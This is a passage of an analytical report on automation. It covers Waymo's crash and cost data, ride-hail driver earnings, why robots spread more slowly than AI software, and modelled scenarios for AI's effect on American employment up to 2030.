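The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's data come from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the federal road safety agency. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

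Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Differences between cities are a better reason for caution. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Some of that difference may come from differences in how often people report crashes.

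Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 against a predicted 169. This difference is plausible because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types across all American operators, which requires no mileage figures. It also finds relatively few intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this design cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

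Insurance claims provide a separate check because they depend on who was liable rather than on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were nearly as large compared with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance systems. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this research, so it is not fully independent either.

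The evidence is now strong for injuries but not for deaths, because Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate that would produce only about three deaths over Waymo's entire record. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars in these data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results don't measure other companies' safety. 刘 reports 17 known crashes involving Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, but a safety monitor was in the car each time, so these crashes are a poor guide to how the fleet performs without one.

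### What limits expansion once the driving works

The price of the car is becoming less of an obstacle for robotaxis. Waymo is aiming for less than $50,000 per vehicle, and Baidu's RT6 costs $28,000 to $30,000, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*. Waymo's cars in California each give about 24 rides a day. At that rate, a $50,000 car used for five years would cost about $1.14 per ride, compared with $3.42 for a $150,000 car. But Wang Haojun, Pony.ai's finance chief, told 刘 that a cheaper car brings little advantage unless operating costs also fall, including those for charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, mobile data, ground crews and remote staff.

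Some of these costs grow with distance, even when the car is empty. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left cars badly placed. If the fleet has outgrown demand, more cars in California would add few rides for now.

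Each new city also takes preparation. Waymo's staff first drive the streets to build a detailed map, then test the software with a person at the wheel, then let employees ride without a driver before opening the service to the public. The company has become faster at this, but it still starts with a small area. Its service areas in Dallas and Houston each cover about 50 square miles, compared with 350 in Phoenix. Waymo also needs staffed depots ready to charge, clean and repair the cars. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service them (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*).

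Permits depend mostly on the state. Texas and Florida impose few restrictions, while Sacra lists New York and Illinois among the states that block driverless cars. In August 2026, California's regulator approved an expansion from five counties to 18. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists ten foreign countries where Waymo wants to operate, each with its own rules.

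Remote assistance takes little labour on an ordinary day. When a Waymo car's software cannot resolve a situation, the car stops and signals a remote worker, who gives advice but does not steer. This happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile did not improve from the previous quarter. If each stop takes two minutes of a worker's time, the total is about 59 hours a day, or seven or eight shifts for the whole state.

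Requests for remote help can arrive all at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions to ask for confirmation. The remote staff could not keep up, cars blocked the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a problem can affect many cars at once, whereas a human driver who misjudges a dark junction causes only one problem. The freeway pause was similarly broad. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and restored it only gradually from the end of July.

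### Trips and earnings of human drivers

In *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, Darth Sahara (2026) reports estimates by the data firm YipitData that driverless taxis took 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Human drivers may have lost a smaller share of their work, because some driverless rides might not otherwise have happened. If 15 of every 100 rides were driverless and 5 of those would not otherwise have happened, human drivers gave 85 rides. They would have given 90 without driverless taxis if half of the other 10 rides had gone to them, or 95 if all 10 had, which makes their loss at most about 11%.

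Nearly all the evidence on drivers comes from one company, Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings. Between early 2024 and late 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in five cities with driverless taxis and by 2.56% nationwide, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026). The gap between those two declines is about two trips a week for a driver who would otherwise make 80.

An earlier comparison, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Data Shows Robotaxis Are Already Cutting Into Driver Pay*, found a larger gap in pay. Rideshare drivers' hourly earnings fell by 3.8% to 6.9% over a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, and rose by 1% in cities without driverless taxis. But the data cover only one year, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, so a local change in demand or in how the platforms pay drivers could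 explain part of the gap.

Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, but the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have cut their share to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. Using Gridwise data, Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers in Los Angeles, where the fee rate hardly fell, have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

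Average earnings can also rise because the people who earned least have left. Suppose half of 100 drivers earn $10,000 a quarter and half earn $2,000, for an average of $6,000. If 20 of the lower earners quit, the average rises to $7,000, or 17%, although nobody earns more. Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of driverless taxis from the effects of other changes in these markets. The evidence is limited and does not establish how many people have stopped driving because of Waymo.

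## Why robots spread more slowly than software

Factories had robots six decades before offices had chatbots, but robot use is growing more slowly and has spread to fewer kinds of work. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate at which it doubles in about eight years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, doubling in under six months.

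This comparison exaggerates the difference. The robot figure counts machines in use, while Epoch AI estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could support, regardless of demand. Use by firms is growing much more slowly than that capacity. About 25% of American firms use AI, and 28.2% expect to within six months. At that growth rate, the share would double in about three years. That is still faster than robots, though this share doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI.

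Fast growth is also easier from a small base. Humanoid shipments rose more than sixfold in 2025, while agent capacity grew 4.6 times, because makers had shipped only about 2,000 humanoids the year before. AI capacity also depends on physical goods. The computing power of AI chips grew 2.6 times over the same year, and most of the remaining growth in agent capacity came from newer chips that run agents better than their raw computing power suggests.

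A physical product can still spread quickly. But a welding arm works only at its own station, while a chip in a data centre can draft contracts for an office in Ohio by day and check accounts for one in Osaka by night. A better language model can also reach all its users within days, whereas factories have to buy a better gripper before they can use it.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined the senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently and feels difficult, but it may require less computation.

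In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks describes a Swedish demonstration of how much people rely on touch without noticing. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled the matches, dropped one and took about four times as long, although she could still see everything and move her fingers normally. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and most people could not explain how they use them.

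Moravec's paradox describes a pattern but doesn't reliably predict which tasks will stay difficult. Moravec counted perception among the hard problems, but computers have since become very good at recognising images. Robots also weld car bodies more consistently than people do, provided each panel is in the same place every time. Physical work is hard for robots mainly when objects and places vary, and learning to handle that variation takes data.

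### The shortage of data on touch and movement

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no such archive. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (*Science Robotics*, 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot data then reported, which people recorded by steering robots through tasks by remote control, was about one year long.

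Goldberg considers two substitutes for remote control and finds both inadequate. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot accurately recover the three-dimensional movement of fingers from flat images. He recommends using conventional engineering to get robots working in narrow jobs, then learning from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years this way. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach.

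He also points out that filling the gap would take 100,000 years at a rate of one year of data per year. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because the rate of collection can grow. If it started at one year of data per year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.

Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, and in 2025 Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids mainly on video. Brooks concluded that September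 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Huang sells chips to robot makers and Brooks sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids.

Language models weaken Brooks's argument somewhat. As he acknowledges, most researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the world to use language well, and language models managed without it. Robots may likewise not need touch for many tasks. Touch is harder to do without when a camera cannot see the object, such as when a robot has to find the right item in the inside pocket of a bag.

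A lack of data cannot explain every case of slow spread. Basic welding arms need no training data, yet the stock of industrial robots still takes years to double. Waymo has plenty of driving data, with 271 million driverless miles, or about 1,500 years of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company still expands city by city. The lack of data matters most for robots meant to handle varied objects, including humanoids.

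### General-purpose robot models in 2026

Companies have since found ways to gather data without robots. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, describes a model trained on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear while they do manual tasks. About one hour of robot data then adapts the model to each new task and to the robot's body. The model was tested on a set of simple tasks that included folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. It succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for models not first trained on these recordings. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier systems took about 34.

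These results show that robots can learn some fairly delicate work sooner than one would expect from Brooks's argument. They do not show whether video alone is enough, because the wearable devices may record more than video.

GR00T 2, which the chip maker Nvidia presented in November 2026, uses more ordinary video. It predicts how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do, so it can learn from recordings that contain no robot commands. Nvidia's *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration, but its average success rate was only 40%, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天* (易, 2026). Success rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes in total to record.

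Other developers have built similarly large collections. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes over 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers, and gmagazine reports that Dyna Robotics trained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours of human video. The table shows these figures in years of continuous recording for comparison with Goldberg's estimate.

| Training data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
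| --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T 2, robots under remote control | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| GR00T 2, human video | 403,000 | 46 |
| GEN-1, wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna-2, human video | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language and image models | 876 million | 100,000 |

The gap has narrowed from a factor of 100,000 to about 37,000 if only remote-control data count, or to about 900 if human video is just as useful. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Robots do learn from watching people. In one of Nvidia's experiments, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video increased.

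Robot models also improve fairly predictably with more data. Xiaomi tested robots on four household tasks in rooms they had never seen. The robots succeeded 26% of the time with no earlier training on movement, 53% with 2,500 hours of gripper recordings, and 75% with 20,000 hours. The last doubling of the recordings cut failures from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth, much the same proportion as the earlier doublings.

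If every further doubling also cut failures by about a fifth, reaching 99% success would take around 15 more doublings, or about 650 million hours (75,000 years) of recording. This is a long extrapolation from a few tasks, and its closeness to Goldberg's figure is a coincidence. But it suggests that making a robot reliable through general training alone would take a huge amount of data. GEN-1 reached 99% with far less data because it also practised each task.

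Precision makes the requirement steeper. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole and varied the gap between the two. In each case the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N:

failure rate ∝ N^−k

Halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with a 10-millimetre gap (k = 0.72, so 2^(1/0.72)) and about 38 times as many with a 4-millimetre gap (k = 0.19). Adding a camera to the robot's wrist made it more precise, so better hardware can replace some of the data. The arms learned each task from scratch, and a model with broad earlier training might need fewer demonstrations.

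The regularities found so far apply more to models' predictions than to robots' completed work. *RoboJEPA* (2026) used results from models with up to 2 billion parameters to forecast the errors of models up to four times as large. These were errors in predicting what will happen next, and Xu and colleagues caution that the error in a robot's predicted movements does not reliably indicate whether it completes the task. More hours of robot recordings may also add less than their number suggests. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the recordings are highly repetitive, and *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites experiments in which more varied data often helped more than further examples of the same situation.

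Models built for office work can now control robots. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, and one of its founders later cited the lack of robot data. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved the researchers from a second team into its general research group in November 2026 because models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved directly useful for robotics. OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is weaker evidence of that usefulness than test results are. Astra scored 74.8% on one robot benchmark, according to 易, but took 18.56 seconds for each decision. At that speed, it could make four decisions in the 84 seconds that Figure's robot took to load parts at BMW. A fast version of GR00T 2 needs about an eighth of a second per decision, so developers now combine a slow model that plans with a fast one that moves the arm.

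### Small errors over many steps

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can still fail at most long tasks. It would complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99^100), assuming the steps are independent and any failure ruins the job.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

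The same arithmetic applies to AI agents in an office, but their errors are usually easier to undo. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program, run tests and restore the old version. An employer can also have it try ten times and keep the best result. If a robot cracks a windscreen, someone has to clear away the glass and supply a new windscreen before the robot can try again. Some office errors are irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong account, and employers have good reason to keep a person in charge of those tasks.

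Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. If a robot notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes a 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%. GEN-1 can do some of this. When a washer slips in its grip, for example, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. At 99% reliability, the chance of such a run would be about one in 70 million, so the robot must be much more reliable than that at this task. However, the company chose which runs to publish. It also says that GEN-1 has not reached 99% on every task and that some jobs need higher reliability than that.

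The reliability a buyer needs depends on how much harm a mistake does. Ambi's robots drop a parcel a few times an hour. If Ambi's 22 years of data cover all the time the robots spent sorting 100 million parcels, they handled about 520 an hour, and three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. This is good enough for a sorting centre, where someone can pick up the parcel. A similar rate of serious errors would be intolerable in a taxi, which helps explain why Google's project took eleven years to offer driverless rides to the public.

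### What the buyer pays

A chatbot subscription can pay for itself quickly. If it costs $360 a year and the employee costs $80,000 for 2,080 hours, or about $38 an hour, it needs to save only 9.4 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week. In Microsoft's trial, Copilot reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, about seven times as much, though the employer gains only if the freed time is useful. If the results are disappointing, the employer can usually cancel within a year.

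Heavy use of agents costs more. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026. At the same $38 an hour, the tool would have to save each developer about five hours a week to cover its cost.

A robot's buyer also has to pay for integration, which includes grippers, programming, safety equipment and changes to the workplace. The payback time is

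payback in years = (price of robot + integration cost) / (yearly labour cost saved − yearly upkeep)

Suppose a robot arm costs $50,000 and integration costs $100,000. The arm does the work of one person per shift, whose labour costs $26 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and upkeep costs $5 per hour of use. On one shift, the buyer saves $52,000 a year in labour and spends $10,000 on upkeep, so recovering the $150,000 takes about 3.6 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

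| Assumption | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Arm costs half as much | 3.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| Integration costs half as much | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Integration costs twice as much | 6.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Arm replaces only half of each worker's hours | 9.4 years | 4.7 years | 3.1 years |

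Whether a robot is worth buying depends heavily on how many hours it is used, which favours large plants that run day and night. The robot also has to take over most of a job, because if it does half the work and a person must stay nearby for the rest, the employer may save no wages. On these assumptions, halving the price of the arm helps less than halving the cost of integration, so cheaper robots alone would not bring many small workshops into the market.

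Payback also depends on the product staying the same. A workshop that changes its product every two years would have to pay for much of the integration again before a single-shift robot had recovered its cost. Payback takes longer where wages are low. If labour cost $6 an hour instead of $26, the robot would save only $2,000 a year after upkeep on one shift and would take 75 years to pay for itself. A chatbot would need to save an office worker earning $6 an hour about 70 minutes a week to cover its cost.

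Robot trials can also fail after a company has paid for them, and they leave more equipment to remove than an abandoned chatbot does. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, in October 2025. By February 2026 it had stopped using the system in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon gave no reason and said it would keep using the underlying technology, so not all of the investment was lost.

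### Safety rules, old equipment and parts

A fixed robot arm stops when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over. Brooks explains that humanoids stay upright by constantly driving their motors, so their legs can swing with great force in a fall. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and, by his calculation, needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. In late 2025 the industry was still working to extend its safety standards to humanoids. Until a robot meets those standards, employers have to keep it apart from people, which removes much of the benefit of a machine meant to work in places built for people.

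Fixed robot arms have had established safety standards for decades, so safety approval does not explain their slow growth. Most office software needs no comparable approval, though software for law and medicine is a partial exception.

Existing equipment slows the adoption of better machines. If industrial robots last twelve years, as the International Federation of Robotics assumes, and those in use are evenly spread in age, about 8% need replacing each year. A much better model would therefore take six years to replace half of them, even if every buyer chose it. This delay matters less in new factories, which have no old robots to replace. It would also matter less if new software could run on old arms, but many lack the cameras and sensors it needs.

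Robots also need precision gears, motors, bearings and often rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets, and Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus. But parts do not seem to be the main limit at present, since AgiBot's executives say they lack worthwhile uses for robots more than capacity to build them. Factories can also raise output quickly when customers are willing to pay, as they have in the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Parts could become a serious limit if demand for robots grew at a similar rate.

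### How the difference could narrow

Integration is the cost that general-purpose models are most likely to reduce. An engineer who can show a robot a task five times may not need weeks to program it. Skills may also become easier to copy between machines. In one of Nvidia's tests, a robot succeeded 65% of the time at preparing filter paper for a chemistry experiment after training on demonstrations by people, without any remote-control data for that task. Nvidia planned to release GR00T 2's weights and code in December 2026, and Foxconn is already applying the model to server manufacturing. If such models work reliably, a robot maker could improve machines already in use much as a software company updates a program.

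The International Federation of Robotics likewise says that easier programming and integration are cutting the cost of deployment. But it expects installations to grow slightly more slowly through 2029 than they did over the past decade. Either it expects the new models to matter mainly after 2029, or it has underestimated them. A robot that learned a task from five demonstrations and succeeded 95% of the time would still fail about twice an hour on an 84-second cycle, and engineers would still have to install safety fences or redesign conveyors.

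Subscription numbers overstate how quickly software spreads inside firms. The typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth working day, and AI tools increased the amount of code programmers wrote far more than the number of releases. Firms also face integration costs when an agent does more than answer questions, because it needs access to their records, rules about what it may change, and someone to check its work.

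Suppose an employer spends $100,000 connecting an agent to its records, and the agent saves ten employees a tenth of their time. If each employee costs $80,000 a year and the employer can use all the time saved, it gains $80,000 a year and recovers the $100,000 in 15 months, about as long as the robot in the example takes on three shifts. If 100 employees can use the same connection, the employer recovers the money in under seven weeks, before the cost of running the agent. A factory that wants 100 robots can reuse the programming, but it still has to buy 100 arms and find room for them.

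## When effects on jobs can be expected

A capable AI system affects employment only after employers use it, rearrange work around it and decide that they need fewer people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide this process into four stages: developers improve the underlying model, developers build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The later stages can stay slow even if models improve quickly.

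American employers so far use AI for only a small share of work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks in the US economy, and that people used it about 10% of the time when doing those tasks. AI therefore had a part in about 1.4% of all work (0.14 × 0.10). Both inputs are rough. The 14% comes from records of Claude's use in late 2025, and the 10% is a judgement based partly on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI.

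### How jobs disappear without layoffs

An employer that needs fewer people can stop creating positions, then stop replacing those who leave, and lay people off only if it still has too many. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes this order. Layoffs cost money, damage morale and remove the people who know the work well enough to supervise AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Personnel executives see AI's effect mainly in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Payroll records show less hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

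If 15% of an employer's staff leave each year and it hires nobody, 100 employees become 85 after one year and about 72 after two (100 × 0.85²), a reduction of about 28% without layoffs.

| Staff who leave each year | Fall after two years, no hiring | Fall after two years, half of leavers replaced | Time to halve, no hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 28% | 14% | 4.3 years |
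| 20% | 36% | 19% | 3.1 years |

A whole occupation would shrink more slowly than one firm, because many people who leave an employer take the same kind of job elsewhere. Suppose that 15 of every 100 workers normally leave their employer each year, 9 for the same kind of job elsewhere and 6 to retire or change occupation. If every employer stops hiring, the 9 stay where they are. The occupation then loses 6% a year, or about 12% in two years, and employers that want to shrink faster have to lay people off.

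Employers can also cut jobs before they put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. The anticipatory cuts reflect what executives expect, and some may have to rehire.

Official layoff notices almost never cite AI. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, for 46 of about 25,000 dismissed workers. Companies seem more willing to attribute layoffs to AI when they speak to investors than when they report to a regulator, so the true number of layoffs caused by AI may lie between what they tell each.

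### Why earlier technologies took decades

Edison was selling electricity by 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft along the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft, but this saved little.

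Factories gained more from giving each machine its own electric motor than from replacing the engine that drove a shared shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the shift to separate motors from 1880 to 1930. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new layouts, often new buildings, and workers with different skills. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the need for these changes was why electricity did not raise manufacturing productivity strongly until the 1920s, and that computers might follow a similar course. Giving office staff chatbots while keeping the same meetings and approvals is similar to replacing a factory's engine while keeping the shaft.

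Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the effect on official statistics the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are creating something valuable. When the redesign is complete, the 100 employees can produce 120 units a year. Productivity now appears to have jumped, because statisticians never counted the redesign as an investment.

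In this example, the firm needs all its staff during the redesign, but afterwards it could make the original 100 units with 83 people. Small job losses in the first years are therefore compatible with large ones later, but they are equally compatible with a technology that never raises productivity much. The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss later effects, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

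Employment can fall slowly even after a task has become obsolete. One forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* notes that the number of American photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, after digital cameras had already replaced most film. That is about 13% a year, close to what a hiring freeze alone would produce at a firm where 15% of staff leave each year.

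### Why AI could spread faster

Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, whereas factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild. AI could also help firms adopt it. An agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert old documents into a usable form, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. With earlier office systems, firms needed scarce programmers and consultants for much of this work.

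A forecaster on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* suggests watching the heaviest users of AI as closely as the slowest adopters, because the heavy users may force competitors to adapt. For example, a new accounting firm could organise itself around AI agents from the start and undercut older firms before they change.

AI agents could greatly shorten the work of connecting AI to a firm's systems if that work is mostly coding, but they will help less if it is mostly deciding who does what. An agent cannot settle a dispute between two departments or take legal responsibility for an error. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which suggests that adoption still takes much human work. AI has also increased the amount of code that programmers write far more than the number of software releases.

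### Why office jobs may fall first

The case that AI will cut office jobs before manual ones needs five premises:

1. AI can do a larger share of office tasks than of manual tasks.
2. Employers can introduce AI in offices faster than they can install robots.
3. When AI does some tasks, employers need less human labour for the same output.
4. Customers do not buy enough extra output to make up for the labour saved.
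5. Robots do not catch up in the meantime.

The evidence for the difference in capability is strong. Korinek and colleagues put average observed exposure at 0.22 in what they call cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others. The difference in speed is also well supported, since software reaches users without a new machine for each workplace.

Whether employers will need less labour is more contested. Narayanan and Kapoor compare software engineering to a sandwich. The outer layers are deciding what to build and delivering a product that people can answer for, and the middle layer is carrying out the plan. AI has compressed the middle layer, but earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove the outer layers, because firms will keep people accountable and people will move on to deciding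 harder questions. Yet AI already does much of the code review, which is part of the delivery layer, at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Rising demand could preserve jobs in some occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American programming employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions as software became cheaper, whereas farm employment collapsed because people can eat only so much. They expect demand for engineers to keep growing. They also cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that software engineers' employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That estimate is compatible with their expectation if rising demand for software offsets only part of the labour saved.

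This leaves better support for the order of the effects than for their size. Office employment could respond first and still fall very little.

### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model cognitive and other occupations separately. Their cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and clerical jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. This group is broader than office work because it includes nurses and shop assistants. They assume that AI directly affects only this group, and that people who lose cognitive jobs must look for work mainly in the rest of the economy. They present three scenarios without assigning probabilities.

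| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
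| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

AI's share of all work starts at 1.4% in all three scenarios. It would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 in the substantial one and every 10 in the extreme one. The share of American firms using AI is on pace to double in about three years, but this does not rule out the faster scenarios, because firms that already use AI can also use it on more tasks.

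Korinek and colleagues assume that employers first leave vacancies unfilled and lay people off only when that is not enough. They estimate that in normal times 0.63% of cognitive workers leave a job for unemployment each month, or about 7% a year. The 3.9% fall over three and a half years in the substantial scenario could therefore happen without layoffs. Unemployment would still rise, because people who left would find fewer openings.

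In the extreme scenario, nearly all of the fall in cognitive jobs comes after 2027. If employers cut 21.5% of these jobs over 2028 and 2029, that would be about 11% a year, more than normal departures would cover. People are also less willing to leave when jobs are scarce, so employers would turn to layoffs sooner.

Pay can fall instead of employment. The table shows how outcomes for cognitive workers in the extreme scenario depend on how quickly their pay adjusts.

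| Speed of adjustment | Pay in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap closes in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap closes in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

AI could harm office workers even if unemployment is low. So far, however, neither Danish nor American payroll records show a large fall in their pay.

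### Higher demand and more competition for manual workers

Cheaper office work can create work for people who build, repair and care for others. Suppose a home renovation costs $100,000, of which $20,000 pays for design, permits and accounts. If AI halves that $20,000, the total falls to $90,000. At a price elasticity of 1, customers buy 11% more renovations, and builders have 11% more work. The gain is much smaller for cleaners, because little of the price of cleaning pays for office work. AI also creates construction jobs directly, because it needs data centres.

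Korinek and colleagues build this relationship into their model by assuming that different tasks complement each other. But the 34% rise in pay outside cognitive occupations also depends on barriers that keep displaced office workers out. They assume that an unemployed person searching in the other group of occupations is normally 17% as effective at searching as someone from that group, and they cut this to 4% in the extreme scenario. In the model's long run, workers move until both groups earn the same, so the gain to manual workers is partly temporary. The estimated gain may also be too high, because the model doesn't account for unemployed office workers spending less.

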